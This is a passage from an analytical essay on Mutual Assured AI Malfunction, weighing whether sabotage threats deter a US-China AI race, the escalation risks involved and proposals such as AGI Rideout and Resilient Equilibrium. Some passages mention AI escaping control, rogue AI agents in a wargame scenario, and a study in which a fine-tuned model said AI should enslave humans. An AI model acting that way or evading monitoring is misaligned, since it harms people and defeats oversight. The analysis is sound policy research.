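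Abecassis gives one argument in MAIM's favor, which is that governments are often averse to risk. Risk-averse leaders might treat a gain of 100 as worth only 60. With S and K unchanged, their threshold would be 40/70, or 57 percent, so they might hold back even though racing had the higher expected payoff.

The same leaders might take more risks if they thought a rival was about to dominate them. A government might also leave the decision to private companies because it feared that any interference would ruin the country's chance of winning. Executives would then choose whether to race, and their gains and losses differ from the country's. Abecassis asks why, if sabotage is such a natural response, neither the United States nor China has openly tried to stop the other's AI progress with anything stronger than export controls.

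### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with mutual assured destruction on seven points. The last column of the table shows what each point means for a state deciding whether to race.

| Factor | Nuclear deterrence | AI sabotage | Effect on the racer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red line | A nuclear launch is unmistakable | AI progress is gradual | Lowers d, because rivals may act too late |
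| Visibility | States can see missiles coming | States may miss a project or misjudge it | Lowers d |
| Attribution | The victim knows who attacked | AI could make an attack look like another state's work | Little, because rivals know whose project they want to stop |
| Surviving a first strike | Enough weapons survive to strike back | Nobody knows whether a victim of advanced AI could strike back | Raises G, because a winner may be safe from retaliation |
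| Success of the response | A defender cannot stop every warhead | Sabotage may fail, and developers can rebuild or move | Lowers d |
| Control | Warheads do not launch themselves | AI systems may escape control | Lowers G for a racer that believes it, and gives rivals another reason to attack |
| Shared understanding | Both sides know that retaliation would follow | Few people yet understand MAIM | The racer may underestimate d |

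Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation or attribution, and that nuclear deterrence has worked even when its theoretical assumptions did not fully hold.

They are right about attribution. Anonymity may even raise d, because rivals who expect to stay hidden have less to fear from an attack.

The reply on retaliation only partly succeeds. MAIM does not require weapons that survive a first strike, but the sabotage has to work before the project is complete, because a state that waits until its rival has superintelligence may be too late to do anything. A nuclear power, by contrast, can still inflict terrible damage after an enemy has launched its missiles.

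Mazarr goes further and argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. He says the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could escape retaliation by striking first. Under MAIM, both sides would have to stay ready to strike first. That might still discourage racing, but it would not reassure them as much that waiting is safe.

Hendrycks and Khoja's reply also barely addresses the rows on visibility, the success of sabotage and shared understanding. These would matter even without the comparison between MAIM and nuclear weapons, because they affect how likely sabotage is or how likely the racer thinks it is. MAIM's proponents respond more directly when they claim that states can cripple centralized projects, but this does not establish that a state would use force against a nuclear-armed rival.

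### When holding back costs as much as losing

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argued that a state that halts its AI program bears "essentially the same costs" as a victim of sabotage, because it loses the program either way, so it might as well keep going and hope the sabotage fails.

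In the racer's rule, this means S is about equal to −K. The threshold is then 100 percent, so only certain sabotage would deter. The threat works because being sabotaged is worse than holding back, by S + K. That difference is 30 in the starting case, and when it shrinks to zero, the threat no longer works.

The objection is convincing if a government has to shut down its whole AI industry, but under MAIM it would have to give up less. A country could avoid an intelligence recursion while its companies continued to sell AI services and improve their models by other means. It would keep its researchers and data centers, and complying with a limited demand would leave it better off than having its projects destroyed.

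But S also depends on what the rival does. If China demanded that the United States hold back while Chinese companies raced ahead, American leaders might expect to end up under Chinese domination. This is the case where S is −50, and no chance of sabotage will deter a state unless its rivals add severe punishment. To deter, a threat therefore has to come with a believable promise that the state making it will hold back too.

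Delaney thinks such an arrangement is possible, though the commitment problem is again an obstacle. He argues that the United States would probably escalate if China attacked American projects while expanding its own, but that a Chinese government frightened enough to attack would probably also accept limits on Chinese AI. If American leaders believed this, S might rise from −50 to 20, which would lower the threshold to 73 percent. While S was −50 and K was 10, even malware that raised d to 100 percent could not deter them.

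### Slowing a racer that will not stop

A threat that fails to stop a racer may still, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, steer it toward a safer method.

This is easiest to see with a third option. Suppose a government can pursue an intelligence recursion worth 100, run a slower program worth 70 with humans in charge of the research, or hold back, which is worth 20. Without sabotage, it would choose the recursion. But if rivals have a 60 percent chance of stopping a recursion and only a 20 percent chance of stopping the slower program, and the government loses 10 (K) when its program is stopped, the recursion is worth 34 on average and the slower program 54. The government would switch to the slower program, but it would not hold back, since both programs are still worth more than 20.

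In this example, a 42 percent chance of sabotage is enough to make the government give up the recursion, compared with 73 percent if its only alternative were to hold back entirely. Partial restraint is therefore a more realistic aim than a complete halt. But outsiders would have to be able to tell the two programs apart. Otherwise they would be equally likely to attack either one, and the government would have no reason to switch.

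The racer's other option is to protect its program from sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja treat the cost of protection as a point in MAIM's favor, but whether it is one depends on how long the defenses take to build. A government that puts d at 80 percent expects racing to be worth 12, so it holds back. If better security cuts d to 40 percent but the lost time reduces G to 80, racing is worth 44, and the threat no longer deters the government. If the same security takes so long to build that G falls to 30, racing is worth 14, and the government still holds back.

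Gekker and colleagues estimate that AI laboratories need at least five years to reach RAND's highest security level, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument in the near term. That argument would weaken once the racing state had built its defenses, because the state would still have the protection after the work of building them was finished.

The reply about partial restraint succeeds, but it defends a weaker claim than the one in TIME. Sabotage that slows a race or steers it away from recursion may be worthwhile, and it fits the exercises Abecassis described, in which both sides slowed down but neither stopped. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that in practice no state would pursue dominance no matter the consequences if it expected such a strong response. They offer no evidence for this beyond the reasoning itself, which is least convincing when a government fears that holding back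 would be fatal.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney's estimate of about 25 percent rests on three premises about a race in which the United States leads and China threatens sabotage.

*China expects disaster (about 70 percent).* The premise is that if the United States alone had superintelligence, China would expect near-total disempowerment, which he defines as the Communist Party falling from power or China ceasing to be a great power. He supports this by arguing that Chinese spies can follow American progress and that an intelligence explosion lasting months or years would give them time to notice. But spies can report on a new technology without being able to predict its effects. Nuclear deterrence might also survive, since an attempt to disable China's arsenal could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

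*China attacks (about 60 percent).* Given that fear, this step requires China to delay American AI by at least six months. Delaney's possible methods include killing leading researchers and hiring American criminals to cut a data center's cables. He thinks China would take great risks to protect its sovereignty, because the United States has sometimes sought to overthrow governments that challenged American core interests. But the United States might leave China alone even if it gained a decisive advantage. It could then win a confrontation, though not necessarily at a low cost, and the effort could divert resources from explosive economic growth at home.

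China also has reasons to wait. It might expect to keep up by copying American models, and it would fear retaliation. Missile attacks on a rival's civilian AI projects would break strong international norms, although Delaney notes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal. He thinks physical attacks on AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan.

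*The United States backs down (about 60 percent).* Delaney argues that the American public cares more about avoiding a nuclear war than about dominating the world. A negotiated slowdown could leave both countries secure and give the United States most of what it wants. But politicians might see a concession as weakness, and officials might think China was bluffing, because it has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence. China could show that it was serious by escalating one step at a time.

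Delaney multiplies his three credences and says he treats the premises as largely independent. But he defines each later premise as conditional on the earlier ones. If his credences follow those definitions, multiplying them is correct whether or not the premises are independent.

Independence matters only if Delaney reached the last two figures separately. Suppose that, given China's fear, there is a 60 percent chance that China attacks and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down if attacked. If China attacks exactly when the United States would back down, both happen 60 percent of the time, and the overall figure is 42 percent. If attacks tend to come when the United States would resist, both may happen as little as 20 percent of the time, and the overall figure falls to 14 percent. Delaney recognizes one reason to expect the higher end, which is that China is less likely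 to attack if it expects strong escalation. But an attack could also anger Americans who would otherwise have favored a deal.

The estimate does not quite measure deterrence. If the threat of sabotage persuaded the United States not to race at all, China would have no reason to attack, so the second premise would be false even though the threat had worked. Delaney mentions this possibility and adds that the United States might race in secret instead.

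Delaney's first two figures give a rough value for d, if a six-month delay would be enough to make the United States lose the race. Their product, 42 percent, is just above the 40 percent needed to deter a racer that faces heavy punishment and well below the 73 percent needed without that punishment. On these numbers, the threat would deter a state from racing only under favorable assumptions.

### Game models of the race

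Two RAND studies treat the race as a game between two countries. In the first, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), each country chooses a normal or an accelerated program without knowing the other's choice. Exactly one country will build AGI and receive a benefit, A, while the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If either country accelerates, both suffer a harm, c, which stands for dangers such as loss of control or war.

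If both make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of getting there first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Accelerating alone therefore increases a country's expected benefit by

(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

When this is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, regardless of what the other does, though both would be better off if neither accelerated. When c is larger, mutual restraint becomes stable, but a race remains stable too, because each country still wants to accelerate if it expects the other to.

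For example, if A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20 percent, accelerating alone brings an extra 24. Both countries race if c is 10, but they could sustain mutual restraint if c were 40.

Abraham and colleagues then have the countries choose in repeated rounds until AGI arrives, with the same chance of arrival in each round. Each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does so once. This threat can keep both on the normal program if AGI is likely to take many more rounds and, until then, both do better under normal development than in a race. The threat is weaker if AGI seems close, because the countries would have less time to benefit from avoiding a race. It also fails if they cannot detect each other's acceleration.

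The model does not include sabotage, but it is simple to add. Suppose rivals sabotage any state that accelerates alone, with a chance d of cutting that state's odds back to 50 percent. The expected gain from accelerating is then (1 − d) × 24. With c at 10, mutual restraint becomes stable once d exceeds about 58 percent.

The same threat is less useful once both countries are racing. Each already faces the shared danger, and slowing down alone would give the other better odds of winning. Unless sabotage harms its victim in some further way, a country with any chance of avoiding it gains by continuing to race. The threat could therefore help preserve an agreement more easily than it could create one.

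*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes sabotage among the policies that the United States and China can choose. Its first model is also a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but both countries end up sabotaging each other as part of their competition, and the sabotage does not end it.

Root then adds destabilizing "wonder weapons", repeated choices and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes the competition worse. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, found that repeated choices can support restraint under the right conditions. Such results depend heavily on the benefits and drawbacks that the modeler assigns to each choice, and neither study estimates these from evidence about real governments.

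Shared danger could change the outcome in both studies. In Root's final model, accumulating risks such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI could create conditions for cooperation. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the danger in the same way. If one country thought the danger was small, it would keep racing, and the other would have reason to race too, however serious it thought the danger was.

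## Could sabotage lead to war?

A government whose threat of sabotage fails to stop a race must either back down or attack. If it attacks, the victim's leaders will respond to what they think happened, and they may be wrong. In the strike rule, e is the chance that an operation leads to war. Nobody can estimate it from earlier sabotage of frontier AI projects because there are no confirmed cases, so the best evidence comes from other cyber conflicts, survey experiments and wargames.

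### Faults mistaken for attacks

A war could start because a state mistook an accidental failure for sabotage. Large training clusters break down several times a day, and engineers usually attribute the failures to hardware. They might be less sure if a rival had announced that it was ready to sabotage the project, as MAIM's proponents recommend, and two clusters then failed during a crisis over Taiwan. Finding the real cause could take weeks.

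Bad information can trigger military preparations much faster than that. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, summarizing an analysis in the American magazine The National Interest, describes an AI-assisted intelligence report of September 26 that misidentified a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The report claimed the ship carried materials for a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to intercept it before senior officials learned that the claim was false.

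*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) recounts that American and Soviet early-warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks many times during the Cold War. Leaders then had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. A government that has lost a training run has more time, because its missiles and armed forces still work and it loses little by waiting for engineers to find the cause.

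Automated defenses could shorten that time. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* describes a dialogue between experts from Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. They warned that a defensive AI system might react automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the reaction for a deliberate attack and retaliate. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, the two governments might have only minutes to work out whether an attack had begun.

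Mazarr and his RAND colleagues think MAIM would make such mistakes more likely, because each side would watch the other's AI work with near-paranoid intensity. They foresee a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Even a 2 percent chance each year that a false alarm led to war would add up to about 18 percent over ten years.

### Blaming the wrong government

Once an attack has happened, who the victim thinks was responsible matters a great deal, even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that attribution is not very important for deterrence.

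In February 1998, while the United States was considering airstrikes on Iraq, someone broke into Pentagon computers. American officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. In 2018, Russian military hackers disrupted the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware that contained false clues pointing to North Korea. Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to improve such disguises by imitating another country's coding style. They also say an attack might come from an autonomous AI with no clear operator, which would leave nobody obvious to punish.

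A third country that wanted to weaken both the United States and China could sabotage an American AI project and frame China. Washington would suspect China first, because China has the most obvious motive, so a few planted clues might be enough. MAIM would make the deception easier by leading each side to expect sabotage from the other.

In wargames, doubt about who the attacker was has usually slowed players down. The Republic of Agora (2025) reposted a report on a series of cyber games in which players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure whether a government was responsible. One player wanted to "stall for time, yet take forceful action". RAND found something similar in games about a Chinese campaign to stir up unrest over AI in the United States. The campaign ended in physical attacks on AI infrastructure, and players struggled to establish who was responsible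 in time for the answer to be useful.

These games suggest that confidently blaming the wrong culprit is more dangerous than being unsure whom to blame. Uncertainty gives leaders a reason to wait, and they tend to do so, at least in a game.

### Damage beyond the target

In 2017 Russian military hackers hid malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The malware, known as NotPetya, spread around the world and crippled companies with no part in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, including the shipping firm Maersk. American officials estimated the damage at about $10 billion. A careful attacker can limit this kind of harm, as Stuxnet's designers did by having the worm check for particular equipment before it damaged anything. But criminals have also stolen cyberweapons from the American government and used them, according to *International Races for Risky Technologies*.

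AI projects share much of their infrastructure with other users. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle sell cloud services to the Pentagon. If American officials found a Chinese intruder in one of those companies' systems, they might not be able to tell whether the target was an AI training run or military data. An attack on a power plant that supplies a data center could also black out hospitals, and deaths would make it harder for the attacked country's leaders to avoid retaliating.

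The victim's armed forces may also use the AI that the attacker damages. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a study for the British Foreign Office, examines attacks on AI in military systems and critical infrastructure and warns that they could undermine strategic stability. It notes that researchers have studied this danger much less than the effects of military AI that works properly. A general whose planning software suddenly gave strange answers could reasonably suspect that an invasion was coming, even if the saboteur had only wanted to slow the company that made the software.

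An attack on a site abroad, such as an AI campus in the Gulf or a chip factory in Taiwan, would involve another government. The host country might treat it as an attack on itself, and the United States would have to consider its promises to protect that country. NATO members have agreed since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger their mutual defense clause, but they have not invoked it in response to one. When Iranian hackers disrupted Albania's government services in 2022, Albania reportedly considered invoking the clause but broke off diplomatic relations with Iran instead.

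### When covert sabotage fails

A failed covert attack can leave the attacker worse off. If the victim tightens its security and puts more effort into its program, as Iraq did after the bombing of Osirak, the attacker faces a faster rival and has fewer ways to attack it.

The wider range of cyber options that MAIM's proponents recommend would make missiles less tempting as long as those options worked. If they stopped working, a government that still thought its survival was at stake might use missiles.

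Suppose covert sabotage has a 1 percent chance of starting a war, an overt cyberattack 10 percent, and a missile strike 50 percent. Suppose also that each of the two cyber steps has a 30 percent chance of stopping the rival's project, and the attacker moves to the next step whenever one fails. The total chance of war is

0.01 + (0.99 × 0.7 × 0.10) + (0.99 × 0.7 × 0.90 × 0.7 × 0.50)

or about 30 percent. An attacker that gave up after the overt cyberattack would face about 8 percent, and one that gave up after the covert attempt only 1 percent. The figures are illustrative, but a government considering a "safe" first step should ask whether it would really stop there.

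### Pressure to strike first

If two countries each have hackers inside the systems of the other's AI project, each may gain by attacking first. The first to attack slows its rival while its own project is still running, and it uses its access before the rival finds and removes it. Each also has to consider that the other may be about to attack for the same reasons.

The pressure to strike first is weaker here than it would be between two nuclear forces that a surprise attack could destroy. A country whose data centers had stopped working could still hack or bomb the attacker's, so the attacker could not expect to escape retaliation. The danger would grow if the armed forces depended on AI in those data centers for cyber operations or missile defense, because an attack on an AI project would then also be an attempt to disarm the country.

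### How states have answered cyberattacks

Cyber conflict has been much rarer and milder than these possibilities suggest. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists, 2001–11* (2014), the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness found that only 20 of 126 pairs of rival states had engaged in cyber conflict, and that the incidents were limited in number and severity. Their data leave out operations that stayed secret, but those were also the least likely to provoke a war.

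Governments that do respond usually stop short of force. The United States answered NotPetya with sanctions and criminal charges. After Stuxnet, American officials blamed Iran for flooding American banks' websites with traffic and for malware that wiped tens of thousands of computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco. Cyberattacks can also take the place of violence. When Iran shot down an American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off an airstrike, and the United States reportedly hacked Iranian military computers instead.

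An experiment supports the idea that people treat cyberattacks as less serious than other attacks. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how their country should respond to hypothetical attacks. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack, even when they thought it had done as much harm as another kind of attack. Presidents may reason differently from the public, but the result suggests that they would not always face public pressure to escalate.

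Secrecy also gives both sides a way to avoid war. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson describes how Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones in the Korean War. American leaders knew but kept it quiet because they feared that publicity would create demands to widen the war. The victim of covert AI sabotage could likewise stay quiet and blame a software bug. This would be harder if the AI company, its investors or a journalist had already found out.

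There are exceptions. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, though the two sides were already exchanging fire.

### Would existential stakes break the pattern?

States may have shown restraint because cyberattacks have so far done little worth going to war over. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that publicly known operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. He identifies three characteristics that have confined most of them to tactical uses and expects AI to change all three, though not equally. If cyberattacks become more powerful, past restraint will be a poorer guide to how states will respond.

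Sabotage of an AI project would also differ from earlier cyberattacks in how much the victim thought it had lost. Nobody believed that Stuxnet or NotPetya would decide which country ruled the other. The belief that AI will decide this makes a state willing to attack, and a victim that shares the belief would see its loss as enormous. For example, an American government that expected superintelligence within months, and thought China would get there first if American projects stopped, might see a two-month delay as a mortal threat.

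High stakes can also make leaders more careful. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union thought their survival was at stake, and both looked for a way to avoid fighting. Even a government that regards sabotage as a disaster may conclude that nuclear war would be worse.

Mazarr observes that neither government seems to see AI in such stark terms yet. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there. By most reports, Chinese experts don't expect to be at a profound disadvantage soon, and they think putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. While those views last, e is probably low for a covert operation that kills nobody. It could rise quickly if either government changed its mind, and its rival could then infer very little from the years of restraint.

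### Nuclear threats against cyberattacks

The first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as those on civilians, infrastructure, or nuclear forces and their command and warning systems. The passage does not mention cyberattacks by name, but Wildeford and Delaney read the policy as covering sufficiently damaging ones.

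In its 2022 review, the Biden administration put more weight on nuclear attack and said the fundamental role of American nuclear weapons was to deter it. The administration still declined to rule out using them first, partly because rivals' non-nuclear weapons could inflict "strategic-level damage".

Under either policy, a nuclear response to a corrupted training run would be far out of proportion, and a Chinese government would have good reason to doubt the threat. An attack that blacked out a region and killed people would fit the 2018 wording more closely. The policies may therefore lead an attacker to avoid the power grid and use quieter methods, against which they give AI projects no protection.

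The United States could instead commit in advance to massive retaliation for sabotage of its AI, an option Wildeford and Delaney mention but call risky. After a successful attack, the government would have to either carry out the threat or lose credibility. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but American planners cannot be sure that the promise would survive an attack that China's leaders thought would end their rule.

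### Breakwater and other wargames

A RAND team has designed a game, Breakwater, to study this kind of escalation. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) explains that the United States or China might attack parts of the other's AI ecosystem, including with military force or cyberattacks, to secure a lead or keep the other from reaching AGI first. The team wants to know when competitors would resort to such attacks, how their beliefs about the timing of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

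RAND presents its findings so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. They can help researchers decide what to examine next, but they cannot provide a value for e.

RAND has run its shorter "Day After AGI" exercises many more times. Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 two-hour runs, drawn from nine crisis scenarios, and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 players per run. In one scenario, players acted as the president's senior security advisers after rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack. RAND reports that the players needed to know who was responsible before they could shape an international response.

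In these exercises, people playing American officials respond to a crisis that RAND has written. The exercises can show what such officials would want to know and which options they would consider first. They reveal much less about how Chinese leaders would react to an American move. A two-hour meeting is also too short to follow a crisis that unfolds over weeks, and players know that nobody will die if they misjudge the risk.

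The broader research has similar gaps. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, says that few people have tested the claim that AI makes accidental escalation more likely. Few have tested the opposite claim either, that familiar habits of restraint would survive AI.

### Does growing sabotage signal resolve?

Hendrycks and Khoja think a state could use each step up MAIM's ladder to signal growing alarm to its rival. This requires the rival to notice the step, know who took it, and understand what would make that state stop.

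Covert sabotage often fails as a warning because the rival's engineers may mistake it for a software bug. The attacker could privately tell the rival that it was responsible, but the rival would then know where to look for the intruder, and the attacker would lose the access that made its next threat believable.

Overt sabotage is easier to notice and to misread. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in which a simulated Chinese attacker disrupted American ports. Even three days of disruption could matter, because American leaders had to work out whether Beijing was signaling, preparing for war or already attacking. Their confusion helped the attacker, which was trying to delay American forces. A saboteur trying to send a limited warning would instead need the victim to understand exactly how limited it was.

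The signal would be clearer if the two governments could talk during the incident. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue included a proposal for a military hotline for AI incidents, which officials could use to explain whether an unexpected operation was accidental or unauthorized. BOL News reports that neither government has formally adopted the group's recommendations, and that experts question how well the existing military channel would work in a fast-moving crisis. A saboteur might also lie on a hotline, so the hotline would be most useful to a government that had done nothing, or that wanted its rival to know what it had done and why.

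A public warning followed by talks would signal alarm with less risk than an attack. An attack shows greater resolve because it demands more of the attacker, but it also gives the rival a reason to think war has begun.

### Damage to an AI's safeguards

Even without starting a war, sabotage could cause a disaster by making the victim's AI more dangerous. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20 percent of selected questions unrelated to code, including some answers that said AI should enslave humans. A saboteur who only wanted to make a model write bad code might also make it misbehave in ways nobody had planned.

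An attack on cluster software could also disable the tools engineers use to monitor and stop their AI agents. After the attack, the developer might restart from a checkpoint saved before it trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, and rush the remaining safety work to make up for lost time. Security staff searching for intruders would have less time to supervise the AI.

Fear of losing the race adds to this pressure. *Nuclear fallacy*, from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that a huge first-mover advantage would tempt each country to launch an unfinished and unsafe AGI just to keep its rival from deploying one first. A project that expected more sabotage would have another reason to hurry. But a developer that suspected tampering might test its model more thoroughly, and a delay could give safety researchers time they badly needed.

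A government that sabotages a rival's AI program because it fears the rival will lose control of its AI has to weigh the risk of war against the risk of making that loss of control more likely. Cutting the power stops a training run without changing the model, but the victim will notice at once and may retaliate. Quietly corrupting the data or weights is less likely to start a war, but it could more easily leave the victim running an AI that nobody, including the saboteur, understands.

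## Should AI projects be hardened, left exposed or opened to inspection?

A state could reduce some of the dangers of sabotage by hardening its AI projects. "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, advises against hardening them heavily, because a state that feels safe from sabotage has less reason to restrain its AI development. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a race between opaque, heavily hardened projects would cause panic and uncontrolled escalation. Several critics of MAIM would protect AI projects anyway and look for other ways to keep the peace.

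### The 1972 treaty as a model

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile-defense sites each, later reduced to one, with at most 100 interceptors per site. Neither country could defend its whole territory, so each remained vulnerable to retaliation. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002, which shows that bitter rivals can accept limits on their own defenses for decades.

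But while the treaty left cities vulnerable, both countries protected the missiles they would retaliate with by keeping them in hardened silos and on submarines, so neither could gain much from a surprise attack. Under the proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, AI projects would stay vulnerable, so a state could gain by attacking its rival's project first.

An agreement to leave AI projects vulnerable would also be harder to verify than limits on missile defense. Satellites can photograph the radars and launchers of a missile-defense site, but they can't show whether engineers have repaired a software flaw. A government could promise to stay vulnerable and secretly improve its security, or keep its promise and still be suspected of cheating. Interceptors only stop missiles, but the security measures that keep out foreign saboteurs also keep out thieves and other criminals.

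### Who else could exploit the weakness?

Delaney lists policies for people who prefer MAIM to an American race: building data centers in remote places, forgoing RAND's highest security level, making China more aware of the dangers of racing, and preparing plans to halt a rival's project. Forgoing only the highest level seems like a reasonable compromise, because the level below it should already stop criminals and most routine state operations.

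A developer can't leave a weakness that only one government can use, because any group that found it could use it too. AI tools may help less skilled attackers find it. A stolen model could then reach terrorists, which MAIM's own nonproliferation policy is supposed to prevent.

Theft by a rival state has a more mixed effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a competitor who can steal the leader's model weights may never fall far behind, which would give it less reason to sabotage the leader.

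Whether exposure is worth these risks depends partly on the alternative. Delaney compares three outcomes: sabotage leads to nuclear war, sabotage leads to a negotiated joint slowdown, or China does not interfere and the United States races ahead. A slowdown would give researchers more time to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend.

Suppose an American official values a future dominated by the United States at 100, a future shared with China at 70, a nuclear war at −100 and a failure of alignment at 0. The official thinks a slowdown would give researchers an 80 percent chance of solving alignment. If sabotage has a 5 percent chance of leading to nuclear war and otherwise produces a slowdown, exposure is worth

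0.95 × 0.8 × 70 − 0.05 × 100

or about 48. The official should then prefer a race only if researchers would have at least a 48 percent chance of solving alignment during one. If the chance of nuclear war is 20 percent, that threshold falls to about 25 percent. People who agree about how sabotage works can therefore still disagree about exposure, because they differ about alignment, war or sharing power with China.

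### Would strong cyber defenses leave only missiles?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also see a danger in good security. Future AI projects may use many AI systems to fix software flaws, along with better guards and closer surveillance of staff. If rivals could no longer hack or infiltrate such a project, they could threaten it only with missiles. A government might then bomb a data center because it wrongly believed that its rival was training a dangerous model there, and the attack could lead to nuclear war. This could happen even if only some rivals lost the ability to carry out cyberattacks, or if their cyberattacks still worked but did too little damage.

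The strike rule, which compares an attack's expected benefit with its expected loss, can test this argument. As before, the disaster a government fears is a loss of 100, a war is a loss of 60 and any operation is a loss of 1. Suppose the government can hack or bomb a project. Hacking removes 30 percent of the risk and has a 1 percent chance of starting a war, while bombing removes 60 percent and has a 50 percent chance.

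If the government can either hack or bomb the project but not both, it should hack unless it is at least 98 percent sure that the project will bring disaster. If better defenses rule out hacking, bombing becomes worthwhile at 52 percent. A government that is 70 percent sure would therefore switch from hacking, with a 1 percent chance of war, to bombing, with a 50 percent chance, which is the danger Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe. But a government that is only 30 percent sure would switch from hacking to doing nothing.

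The argument also depends on how well hacking works. If a hack removes only 10 percent of the risk, the government would prefer bombing once it was 59 percent sure. Better cyber defenses would lower that threshold only to 52 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that cyberattacks have rarely done severe, targeted damage, even in wars between states with strong cyber forces. If that is still true, defending against hackers would do little to encourage bombing.

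Physical protection would make bombing less attractive too. If developers spread their work over many sites, so that bombing removed only 30 percent of the risk, a campaign that carried a 50 percent chance of war would never be worthwhile. The most dangerous time might be the years of construction, when a frightened rival could decide to bomb before the sites were finished. Even then, the rival could instead bribe employees or attack the public power grid.

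Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that deterrence could give safety researchers more time, but they think the delay would be temporary because better algorithms and distributed training would eventually let developers do without large data centers. They can't tell whether deterrence or an open race would bring a higher risk of nuclear war.

### AGI Rideout

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), who work at RAND, propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States prepare to withstand an attack. In nuclear planning, to "ride out" an attack means to absorb it and respond afterwards, instead of launching missiles on the first warning. They draw on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable.

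Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy with two parts. The United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attack would interrupt progress less. It would also develop ways to counter its adversaries' AI-enabled military capabilities as these change. The strategy is meant to avoid strategic disaster for the United States however AI develops and to keep as many of its long-term options open as possible, rather than to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

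In the strike rule, resilience lowers the share of the risk that a rival could remove by attacking American projects. The countermeasures would make a Chinese breakthrough less threatening to the United States, giving it less reason to attack Chinese projects. The United States could pursue both resilience and countermeasures without an agreement with China or any trust in it.

The strategy works only as well as its countermeasures. These can't protect against a weapon that nobody has imagined, and the people who most fear superintelligence expect that kind of weapon. Some defenses could also frighten a rival. If the United States greatly improved its missile defenses, China might think it was preparing to strike first and block the retaliation, the same fear that led to the ABM Treaty.

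### Mazarr's resilient equilibrium

Mazarr also puts resilience first but adds promises of restraint. He calls his proposal "Resilient Equilibrium", and it has four elements:

- The United States and China would formally promise not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest a plan to subjugate others.
- The United States would learn as much as possible about foreign AI programs and about signs of misuse or loss of control.
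- It would keep investing in AI so that it did not fall decisively behind.
- It would protect its AI infrastructure by hiding, dispersing, hardening and duplicating it, and prepare the rest of society for disruption.

Mazarr considers the last element the most important, and it extends to the power grid, disaster recovery and training for the public. He also wants the United States to keep enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to escape the consequences. He thinks the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to reassure anyone, but that promises could be a basis for further steps.

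The proposal assumes that superintelligence will emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries, and factories would have to make new products. If so, neither country would gain dominance in a single month, and each would have time to respond to the other's gains. If an intelligence recursion instead turned a short lead into a large gap, investment might not keep the follower close enough to feel secure.

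Two of Mazarr's elements also conflict, because if both countries hide and disperse their AI infrastructure, each will find it harder to learn what the other is doing. Hiding backup sites may be harmless, but hiding the main training clusters would make it harder to tell a resilient rival from one preparing a bid for dominance.

### Threats of heavy retaliation

For people who would rather the United States race than accept MAIM, Delaney suggests a credible commitment to severe retaliation against sabotage, along with hardened data centers, distributed training and assurances that the United States does not plan to crush China. A threat of retaliation would do little to stop a hacker or thief who expected to remain anonymous.

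The threat of retaliation and the assurances could also work against each other. A Chinese government that believed the assurances would have little reason to attack, but one that did not believe them might see the threat as a way to protect an American bid for dominance.

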